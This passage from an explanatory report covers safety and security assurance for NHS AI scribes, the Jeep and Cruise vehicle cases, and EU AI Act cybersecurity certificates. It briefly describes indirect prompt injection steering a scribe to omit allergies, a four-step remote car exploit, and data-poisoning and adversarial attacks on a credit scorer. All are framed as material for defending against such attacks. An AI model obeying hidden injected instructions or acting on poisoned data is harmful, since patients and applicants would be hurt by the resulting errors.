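The hospital could restrict the account to adding drafts, record every change to an allergy list, and send an alert when many entries disappear at once. If the testers then tried again to delete an allergy and failed, the hospital could cite their result in the hazard log under this one cause.

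An attack can also alter the note before the doctor checks it. NHS England warns about indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, and gives the example of an attacker extracting personal data. If a scribe reads old letters for background, a hidden instruction in one of them might also make it leave allergies out of the note. The doctor's check would still help, but only as much as it helps with accidental omissions.

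### What the NHS knows about errors

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning about these errors from Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog. The errors appeared in fluent, plausible notes that a busy clinician could easily sign. They may stay in the record if the patient doesn't spot them, and patients often can't tell what the note should have contained. Reports like these show that such errors happen, but not how often.

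Official incident reports are not much help in estimating the error rate either. The MHRA received only five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card scheme in the 12 months to the beginning of May, according to the health-service journal HSJ. They concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts told HSJ that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. Five reports could therefore mean that errors are rare or that hardly anyone reports them. Omissions are especially unlikely to be reported, because someone has to notice them first.

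In a study that NHS England sponsored, clinicians with scribes spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. Emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift, according to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. None of these figures measures whether the notes were right. The time saved could even reduce safety if a hospital fills it with extra appointments, because doctors may then check drafts less carefully, which would lower c.

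The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals. HSSIB says in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that hospitals are adopting them faster while "the safety implications are not fully understood", and that national work has concentrated on efficiency. The investigation will look at how scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to harm and who is accountable. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

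Hospitals can measure omissions themselves by comparing notes with recordings, since a finished note doesn't show what was left out. If patients mention an allergy in one of every 50 consultations, auditors would have to check about 20,000 consultations to find 400 mentions. It would be quicker to have staff play patients and mention an allergy in 400 rehearsed consultations. If the scribe omitted ten, the hospital could estimate the true omission rate for consultations of that kind at roughly 1% to 5%. Real patients are less predictable, so the hospital should still check some real recordings. It can do this only if the supplier keeps the audio for long enough, and NHS England suggests asking about this before purchase.

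### Scribes in use without the required assurance

Some clinicians began using scribes before their employers had done any of this work. Clinical Services Journal's *UK med-tech expert warns* reports that Andrew Whiteley, a former GP who founded the supplier Lexacom, called for urgent action to make products meet NHS standards before anyone uses them on patients. He spoke in the same week that the NHS circulated guidance on the subject. Whiteley has a commercial interest in strict rules for his competitors, but NHS England's guidance also warns that staff may use unauthorised products and bypass local policies.

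In response, NHS England tells hospitals that a pilot does not exempt a supplier from compliance, and it limits pilots to four months. It also tells them not to sign contracts with suppliers that fail national or local requirements. In January 2026 it launched the national registry to help hospitals find suppliers that have provided evidence of compliance. Thirty suppliers had joined by 8 October 2026, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*.

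Suppliers on the registry certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It does not endorse the suppliers, and it leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local organisation, so a place on the registry is not a certificate. The registry saves a hospital from having to collect the documents, but its staff still have to read them.

These measures also depend on hospitals refusing products that lack the evidence. Participants in NHS England's focus groups thought current enforcement of DCB0129 and DCB0160 was insufficient and asked for better tracking and clearer consequences for those who don't comply.

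A hospital that skips the work may have to explain itself at an inquest if a patient dies. In *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), the law firm Weightmans expects inquests to examine how staff were trained, what safeguards could have caught an inaccurate output, and whether anyone had raised concerns beforehand. The hospital may also need to identify which version of the software was running when the scribe drafted the note. For the patient in the skin clinic, that was four months before the prescription.

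## Driverless cars, hacked cars and the link between security and safety

In 2015 two security researchers remotely took control of a Jeep that had been sold lawfully. In 2023 a driverless car with a California permit dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, with no attacker involved. A security assessment could have found the Jeep's weakness, but the driverless car's fault was the kind of problem a safety case is meant to address. Vehicle engineers have separate standards for security and safety, although an attacker can also invalidate a safety case.

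### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek described their attack in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015). The car was a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which they had not modified. Its entertainment and navigation unit had a mobile connection through the American network Sprint. The attack had four steps:

1. The unit had left a network port open, and a message service there accepted commands without a password. Another device on Sprint's network could reach it from far away.
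2. Through this service, Miller and Valasek ran their own commands on the unit's main processor.
3. That processor could not send messages to the brakes or engine, but a second chip in the unit could. The chip accepted new software without checking who had written it, so they replaced its software with an altered version.
4. The altered chip sent messages over the car's internal network, and other components obeyed them as if they came from the car itself.

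In July 2015 they demonstrated the attack on Andy Greenberg, a journalist for *Wired*, who had agreed to drive the Jeep but did not know what they would do. On a motorway they disabled the transmission, so the accelerator stopped working. Later, at low speed in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and Sprint blocked traffic to the open port.

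Some safety features limited the attack. Several components ignored the most dangerous commands unless the car was moving slowly, and the researchers could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. But in 2016, with a laptop plugged into the car, they got round some of these limits by silencing a genuine component and sending false messages in its place, which let them turn the wheel at speed. The limits protected against faulty parts and mechanics' mistakes, but the engineers had not designed them to stop someone who could impersonate other parts of the car.

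### The Cruise accident, 2023

The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the accident of 2 October 2023 for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel published the analysis in January 2024 with its own report on how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

A woman was crossing a junction in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but it struck her, ran over her and stopped.

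The software then misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. Cruise had designed the car to pull out of traffic after such a collision, which is normally safer than blocking a lane. The car moved forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath. A camera on its left side showed her legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. According to Exponent, the car stopped because it detected a fault in the movement of its wheels, not because it had recognised a person.

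Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after a collision like this one. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Road testing alone is unlikely to expose a fault this rare. If the fault occurred once in 10 million miles on average, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have about a 39% chance of encountering it at least once (1 − e^−0.5). If it occurred once in 100 million miles, the chance would be about 5%. A safety analyst could have found the fault sooner by asking what the car does when someone is lying underneath it.

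Cruise's California permits didn't prevent the accident. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them three weeks later, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and saying that the company had misrepresented safety information.

### Separate standards for faults, attacks and driving

| Instrument | Main subject | Relevance to the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Partial for both |
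| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that has no fault but performs inadequately | Cruise |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering over the vehicle's life | Jeep |
| UN Regulation 155 | Legal approval of vehicle cybersecurity | Jeep |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for an automated vehicle | Cruise |

Engineers using ISO 26262 start with hazards and set a safety goal for each. They grade each hazard from A to D, which determines how demanding the safety work must be. The grade depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. In a driverless car, analysts cannot count on a driver to take control and reduce the risk.

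ISO 26262 covers both random hardware failures and systematic faults, according to a table in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026). A broken camera on the Cruise car would have been a clear example of a hardware failure, but the camera worked and the software misunderstood an unusual scene. ISO 21448 fits that failure better because, according to the survey of driving standards in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), it concerns performance limitations and foreseeable misuse.

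ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how engineers should analyse threats, set security goals and verify that the vehicle meets them. UN Regulation 155 makes similar work a legal requirement. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, confirming that its cybersecurity management system meets the requirements. An approval authority then checks how the manufacturer has applied that system to each type of vehicle. The related Regulation 156 covers software updates. The EU has applied Regulation 155 to all new cars since July 2024, but no such rule existed when Fiat Chrysler sold the Jeep. An authority applying the regulation today would have good reason to ask why the chip accepted unsigned software.

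UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. The developer has to write a safety case for the vehicle, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard contains long lists of topics for developers to consider, but sets no pass mark for driving performance and prescribes no particular road test. The developer must choose indicators that show, after launch, whether the claims in the safety case are still true.

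None of these standards replaces the others. A manufacturer could meet ISO/SAE 21434 and still sell a car that drives on after hitting someone. Developers following UL 4600 should consider security where it affects safety, but they need other standards for most of the detailed security engineering.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules contain common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined operating context, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over.

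The UN rules on automated driving come in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation, under a 1958 agreement, is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 agreement, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to put it into domestic law.

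The forum adopted both texts in June, but the UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it draft Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it will enter into force on the date of adoption. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party responsible for the rules, told AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

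In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't explicitly address fully driverless systems. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) therefore describes the states as the main "operational governors" of these vehicles on public roads. In January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, asked for comments on the draft template. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries are expected to begin incorporating all or part of a new template into national rules, but may notify the UN that they cannot. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

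### What the authority examines

Under the UN Regulation, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer first defines the operating context, including the types of road, speeds and weather. It then submits a safety case and shows that it has a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks.

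Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules do not set a single "bright-line" performance figure.

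The authority cannot simply accept the manufacturer's documents. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* describes audits, simulations, track trials and tests in real traffic. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will audit the manufacturer's list of driving scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. For the Cruise car, an auditor could have checked whether the list included a collision with someone already lying on the road, and then asked to see how the car behaved after the collision.

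Auditors also examine the manufacturer's organisation. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have the authority, or a technical service it appoints, check the manufacturer's safety policy for stated objectives, a clear structure of responsibility and evidence of commitment to safety. Even a manufacturer with an excellent safety policy can overlook an important hazard.

The comparison with a human driver can also be made in different ways. Under one proposed text, no method has automatic priority, and the manufacturer should explain the one it uses. It could compare the system's accident rate with that of a population of drivers, or the system's behaviour in particular situations with what a good driver would do. The Cruise accident shows why the method matters. A fault that causes one serious injury in 50 million miles might hardly change the overall accident rate, but comparing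 behaviour would expose it at once, because a careful driver who had just hit something would stay stopped and look.

Some parts of the rules are still unsettled. In papers from September and October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK found that Regulation 185 has requirements with no specific method of assessment and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, so two authorities could apply the same text differently. Another British paper raises questions about the "mitigated risk condition", the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its journey, including after a collision. The Cruise car was trying to reach such a state when it dragged the woman.

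Japan has raised a further problem with systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to steering. An auditor can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause. Japan proposes to identify the main issues first and consider amendments later.

A convincing safety case is necessary for type approval, but it has no legal effect of its own. If the authority is satisfied, it grants the approval, which other countries then recognise. Switzerland asked whether the provisions on the competence of authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the UK replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A weak audit in one country could therefore affect roads in many others.

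Further permissions may be needed. The lawyer Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has its own requirements for authorisation, operator licensing and supervision in use. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating the new rules as the "definitive validation" of the technology.

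After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report serious safety events. The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This measure could help with tailgating, but it would not have helped detect the Cruise fault. Monitoring also depends on honest reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the accident to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

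### Adding an attacker to a safety argument

Most safety analysts assume that parts wear out, people make mistakes and the weather changes, but that nobody is trying to cause an accident. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) proposes a way to revise an existing safety case when that assumption is unreasonable. Analysts set out the case as claims, arguments and evidence, and review how an attacker could affect each claim. They then look for security controls that could support the weakened claims, check how those controls affect the design, and repeat the process if the design changes.

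The hazards stay the same, but their likelihood may change. Bloomfield and colleagues used the example of a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, and found that a significant portion of its safety case had to address security explicitly.

In an invented example, a fleet of driverless shuttles runs day and night at an airport. People step in front of the shuttles a million times a year. The operator claims the fleet will fail to stop for someone less than once every five years (0.2 times a year).

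Each shuttle has two ways to stop. The main driving computer misses one necessary stop in 10,000. A separate emergency brake, with its own radar, misses one in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the same stop is:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Over a million stops, that makes 0.1 failures a year, half the permitted number.

Now suppose that both systems accept software updates through the same mobile connection, and that both check them with the same digital key. An attacker who steals the key can disable both. If q is the fraction of stops that the fleet makes while the attacker controls it, the chance of failure at each stop becomes:

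P(failure) = (1 − q) × 1/10,000,000 + q × 1

The claim holds only if q stays below about one in ten million. The fleet needs to make about 2,740 stops a day, so an attacker who controlled it would use up the remaining margin of 0.1 failures in roughly three seconds. No penetration test could justify a claim that attackers will control the fleet for less than three seconds a year, so the engineers have to change the design.

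They decide to give the emergency brake fixed software and no network connection. An attacker can now disable only the main computer, and the emergency brake still misses just one stop in 1,000. The fleet could make about 100 stops in this state before using up the margin. That would take about 53 minutes, which is a much more realistic target for the operator. The claim still holds if the operator expects no more than one such attack a year and can detect it and halt the fleet within half an hour.

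The figure of one miss in 1,000 may also not hold during an attack. Suppose it came from 3,000 trials without a failure, all at speeds up to 15 miles per hour. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, all 3,000 trials would succeed only about 5% of the time. The trials are good evidence for normal driving, but an attacker who controls the main computer could drive the shuttle at 30 miles per hour, a speed at which nobody has tested the brake. The engineers would need either a speed limiter that the computer cannot override or new trials at higher speeds.

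The table applies the method to other parts of the argument.

| Part of the argument | Original version | What an attacker changes | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about access | Only airport staff can reach the computers | Outsiders can use the mobile connection | State which attackers the case covers, and their resources |
| Claim about messages | A checksum detects corrupted messages | An attacker can calculate a correct checksum | Use cryptographic proof of who sent each message |
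| Claim about supply | Each shuttle matches the one tested | Someone alters the software before delivery | Check the software on every shuttle |
| Test evidence | The test tool records every failure | A compromised tool can hide failures | Compare its results with a separate recording |
| Claim about the future | Staff replace worn parts | New attack methods weaken the defences | Set a date for review and plan replacements |

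Bloomfield and colleagues add claims about confidentiality, which safety analysts often leave out. If the update key or the design of the main computer leaks, nobody is hurt immediately, but an attack becomes more likely.

Some safety and security improvements conflict. Software that cannot be changed remotely protects the emergency brake from a remote attacker, but if the brake's radar has a fault, mechanics must visit every shuttle to correct it. Halting the fleet when something looks wrong limits injuries, but it also makes the airport easier to disrupt, because an attacker only needs to trigger a false alarm. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) make this point about railways and power plants, many of which stop when a fault occurs. They want such systems to be able to recover as well as stop.

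Analysts should question reports of attacks as carefully as they question safety tests. Netkachova and Bloomfield discuss a 2013 presentation in which Hugo Teso claimed he could hijack an aircraft with an Android phone. He had used a flight simulator, and they argue that a proper analysis would show that the simulator did not represent the certified systems on a real aircraft. The Jeep demonstration is much stronger evidence because it used an unmodified production car.

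### How quickly the evidence ages

One objection to combining safety and security evidence is that security evidence goes out of date faster. A measurement of how a brake wears over 100,000 stops should remain useful for years if the brake and its use stay the same, but a penetration test can become outdated as soon as somebody publishes a new method of attack. A manufacturer that includes such tests in its safety case may have to reopen the case every few weeks, and the authority may no longer know which version it approved.

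The objection is right about the evidence, but separating the two documents does not solve the problem. If an attacker can disable the shuttle's brakes, the claim that it will stop for people is false, whichever document contains the penetration test. Netkachova and Bloomfield call a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores the effects of security. Separate teams may also pay for the same analysis twice, or discover late in a project that their requirements conflict.

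It is better to organise the case by how long each part is likely to last. Bloomfield and colleagues separate the claim that a device is acceptable now from the claim that it will remain so, and recommend reviewing the second over different periods. They accept that stronger attackers may shorten the useful life of installed equipment. The shuttle operator could review the brake measurements every two years and the list of known software weaknesses every week. If a new weakness were found in the main computer, the operator would then need to review the claim about detecting attacks within half an hour, but not the measurements of brake wear.

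Design can also make the safety case depend less on recent security tests. If the emergency brake has no network connection, the claim that nobody can alter it over the network stays true without the constant attention needed to support a claim that nobody can break into the main computer. The brake still needs physical security, since a person with tools could tamper with it in the depot.

Safety and security evidence also go out of date at more similar rates for automated vehicles than for older machines. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* points out that software updates change a vehicle's behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track. As with the updated language models described earlier, an update can make last month's safety tests out of date even if attackers have learned nothing new.

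The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers adopt an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes, partly so that authorities don't have to reapprove a model after every update. Fewer approvals would save time and may be necessary for manufacturers to fix security weaknesses quickly. But a manufacturer that changed the shuttle's driving model to fix a security weakness would still have to repeat any stopping tests that the change could affect.

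## What a cybersecurity certificate counts for under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems sold or used in the European Union. Its most detailed rules apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

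In a hypothetical example, a company sells European banks a program that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Each bank installs it on its own computers. Under the Act, the company is the provider and each bank is a deployer, and a national market surveillance authority can investigate both. The company has a European cybersecurity certificate for the program. The certificate helps to show compliance with part of one of the seven articles that set requirements for the program.

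The company has until 2 December 2027 to meet these requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The deadline for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

### The requirements in Articles 9 to 15

The table summarises the seven articles as they stand after the Omnibus, based on the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

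| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the credit scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The program wrongly refuses people with short credit histories |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and check it for bias | Past loans include enough young borrowers |
| 11 | Document how the system complies | A file that authorities can inspect |
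| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | A record of which version scored each applicant |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | Known error rates for self-employed applicants |
| 14 | Let people oversee, override and stop the system | A loan officer can disregard a score |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Few wrong scores, even with missing data or under attack |

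Article 9 resembles part of a safety case. The provider must be able to judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance. The Act gives no figures for these thresholds.

A security assessor could miss a breach of most of these articles. For example, the company might have trained its program on 400,000 past loans, of which only 800 went to people under 25. The program might then wrongly refuse 15% of young applicants who would have repaid, compared with 5% of older ones. If 6,000 such young people applied each year, it would turn away 900, or 600 more than at the lower rate. The company would probably be breaching Article 10, but its cybersecurity certificate would still be accurate because the problem doesn't involve an attack on the system.

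### The presumption in Article 42(2)

Under Article 42(2), authorities presume that a system with a certificate or statement of conformity under the EU's Cybersecurity Act (Regulation 2019/881) complies with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, provided that the references have appeared in the EU's Official Journal (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 42*). The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement "or parts thereof" cover (*Article 42 Presumption of Conformity with Certain Requirements*). The first certification scheme under the Cybersecurity Act builds on the Common Criteria.

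Write Z for the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 and R for the requirements in the certificate. The presumption covers Z ∩ R, meaning the requirements that belong to both. The company still has to demonstrate compliance with:

- any cybersecurity requirements in Z that are not in R
- the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15
- Articles 9 to 14

The overlap between the certificate and Article 15's requirements may be small. Article 15 names several kinds of AI-specific attacks and weaknesses, but the company's certificate in this example came from a conventional evaluation, in which testers tried to break into the program and its database.

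| Concern in Article 15 | Example | Did the testers cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes through ordinary weaknesses | A thief logs in and raises a friend's score | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Fraudsters repay hundreds of small loans under false names, so that the next version learns to trust similar applications | No |
| Model poisoning | Someone has tampered with a pre-trained component that the company uses | No |
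| Adversarial examples | An applicant splits one salary into three entries to raise the score | No |
| Confidentiality attacks | A competitor copies the model by submitting 100,000 applications and recording the scores | Only theft of the model file |
| Model flaws | An applicant leaves a field blank, and the model treats this as a perfect record | No |

The presumption would therefore cover the first row and part of the fifth.

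A presumption is also weaker than proof. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the similar presumption that comes from following a recognised standard shifts the burden of evidence, but the provider still has to comply. If thieves exploited a weakness in the credit scorer that the testers had missed, the authority could still find that the company had breached Article 15.

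The presumption also does not always depend on an independent examination, because a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act can let manufacturers of low-risk products assess their products themselves and issue their own statements of conformity.

### The matching rule in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. It applies to the credit scorer because banks install the program on their own computers. Under Article 12, the company does not have to demonstrate the same security twice.

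If the program and the company's processes fulfil the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the law treats the program as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Like the rule in Article 42(2), this one is limited, and applies only as far as the company's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. It does not extend to accuracy or robustness.

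The Omnibus added this rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3). According to Recital 19 of the Omnibus, the aim was to make the rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact. The new paragraph could mislead if read alone, because it leaves out the words "in so far as". The limit those words set still applies through the paragraph's reference to Article 12, and the recital repeats it.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers assess many products themselves, so a bank should check what the declaration covers. If it covers encryption and software updates but not data poisoning, it has much the same gap as the certificate.

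### Who checks the other requirements

Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that a system meets Articles 9 to 15. For a credit-scoring system, the procedure is internal control, in which the company checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

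No outsider has to examine the program before the company sells it, so in the ISO/IEC terms described earlier, the result is a declaration rather than a certification. The cybersecurity certificate may then be the only independent finding a bank sees, and the bank's staff can easily overestimate what it shows.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can require one. Their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied either harmonised standards (European standards with a recognised legal effect) or common specifications that the European Commission has adopted. Otherwise they must use a notified body.

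AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure. For example, a notified body that assesses a medical device would also check the device's AI against Articles 9 to 15. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements, so a cybersecurity certificate would not be enough.

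Providers must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This means a change that they did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the credit company planned and documented quarterly retraining within fixed limits, it could retrain the program without a new assessment. The security certificate has its own rules on changes, so a retrained program might still have a valid declaration but no longer match its certificate.

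### Harmonised standards and draft prEN 18282

Articles 9 to 15 describe results, such as "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity, but not how to achieve or measure them. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the details. Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

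The draft standard for AI cybersecurity is prEN 18282. According to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft went to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the listed due date of 27 August 2025. The entry lists publication for 12 January 2027 and describes the draft as not harmonised, so it does not yet confer a presumption of conformity.

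Under the draft, the company would first describe the credit scorer's operating context and the assets that need protection. It would then identify vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks are relevant, and choose ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Last, it would test the defences. The draft has separate parts on poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, so it covers most of the rows that the testers in the example left out.

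The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity. A company could protect its training data as the draft requires and still leave its login page without a password. To meet the whole cybersecurity part of Article 15, it needs evidence of conventional cybersecurity as well as evidence of the protections the draft covers.

Even full conformity with the draft would not establish compliance with the Act. CEN-CENELEC say that the draft does not replace the requirements on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights, and that it does not guarantee protection against all attacks. They also allow a provider to substitute another technique for one that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider documents its reasons. This is sensible while the methods are immature, but two companies that follow the same standard may therefore have quite different defences.

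### How HITRUST limits its own certificate

Private certifiers also assess AI security. HITRUST, an American certification organisation, explains in its manual what its AI security certification leaves out. The certification covers security threats to AI that an organisation deploys. It does not cover:

- AI safety, which HITRUST describes as ensuring that the system does not harm individuals
- ethics, including fairness and harmful bias
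- privacy, such as consent to use personal data for training

HITRUST says the certification complements the EU AI Act but does not fully assess compliance with it. The assessors cover most of the Act's security obligations "to some degree", but not its other areas. HITRUST also says the certification is not exhaustive even for security, and tells customers to go further where their use or jurisdiction requires it.

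This account is frank for a seller of the certificate, although HITRUST also uses it to recommend another of its products, a broader assessment of AI risk. If the credit company had this certificate instead of a European one, it would not benefit from Article 42(2), because HITRUST does not issue the certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The company could still put the assessors' findings in its technical documentation, and the authority would judge them on their merits.

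### The case for certification, and the problem of thresholds

Certificates and standards help buyers compare products. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof and every assessor would have to evaluate unfamiliar evidence. A bank choosing among three credit-scoring systems would then receive three security reports based on different tests.

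Legal certainty is another benefit. Under the AI Act, fines for breaching most obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A company is more likely to invest in a product if it knows in advance which evidence an authority will accept. The Omnibus repeatedly mentions this concern and lists the late arrival of standards as one reason for the new deadlines.

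Certification can also make it easier to enter a market. A company that has completed one conformity assessment can sell the same program throughout the EU without preparing separate evidence for each country. Small companies gain most from this because they have fewer staff to do this work. A recognised cybersecurity certificate reduces the work further, but only for the requirements it covers.

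Horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, cannot set how much error is acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a miss rate that would be tolerable in content moderation but unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. A horizontal standard can specify how to measure the miss rate, but someone who knows the sector has to set the limit.

Cybersecurity has this problem too, even though a poisoned data set is just as corrupt in a bank as in a hospital, because the same success rate for attackers can have different consequences. A standard that allowed adversarial inputs to succeed in 1% of attempts might be reasonable for a guarded passport gate, where an attacker who got three tries would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The same standard might be useless for a bank, where someone who could submit 300 automated loan applications would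 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300).

Bisconti and Galisai propose keeping Europe's horizontal standards to define methods and the form of the evidence, and using sector profiles to add thresholds and operating conditions. A profile for credit scoring could set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and require the provider to report its actual rate for each age group. They also warn that a digital technology authority and a sector authority could each assume that the other was responsible for a particular control.

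The Omnibus deals with part of this problem. Under the amended Article 40(2), the Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. Makers of medical devices could benefit, but Annex I, which lists those product laws, does not cover credit scoring. The company and its banks will still have to work out what level of error is acceptable, and defend it if an authority disagrees.

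### What the bank has to do itself

The bank has its own duties under Article 26, which the provider's conformity assessment does not fulfil. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. Banks can meet the duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law.

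The company cannot do this work in advance because some risks depend on the bank's decisions. For example, suppose the company measured a 5% rate of wrongful refusals with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. A cautious bank might raise the pass mark to 70, increasing that rate to 12%, without changing the software, its accuracy at predicting repayment or its security.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The bank has to describe how and how often it will use the program, who could suffer harm and what it will do if harm occurs. It must then notify the authority of the results. The Omnibus lets the bank refer to relevant parts of its data protection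 assessment instead of repeating them.

According to Eduverse, people can also obtain explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. A penetration test report will not help a bank explain why it refused a loan.

Under Article 25, a bank becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to the program, for example by retraining it on the bank's own customer data in a way that the original company had not planned for and that affects compliance. The bank would then need its own conformity assessment. The original company would have to cooperate, and the Omnibus now specifies that this includes supplying sufficient documentation, describing known failures and giving the bank technical access for testing.

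### Systems that comply and still present a risk

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or another public interest. If a market surveillance authority evaluates a system and finds that it fits this description, it must require the relevant operator, such as the provider, to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets. The Commission later decides whether the national measure was justified.

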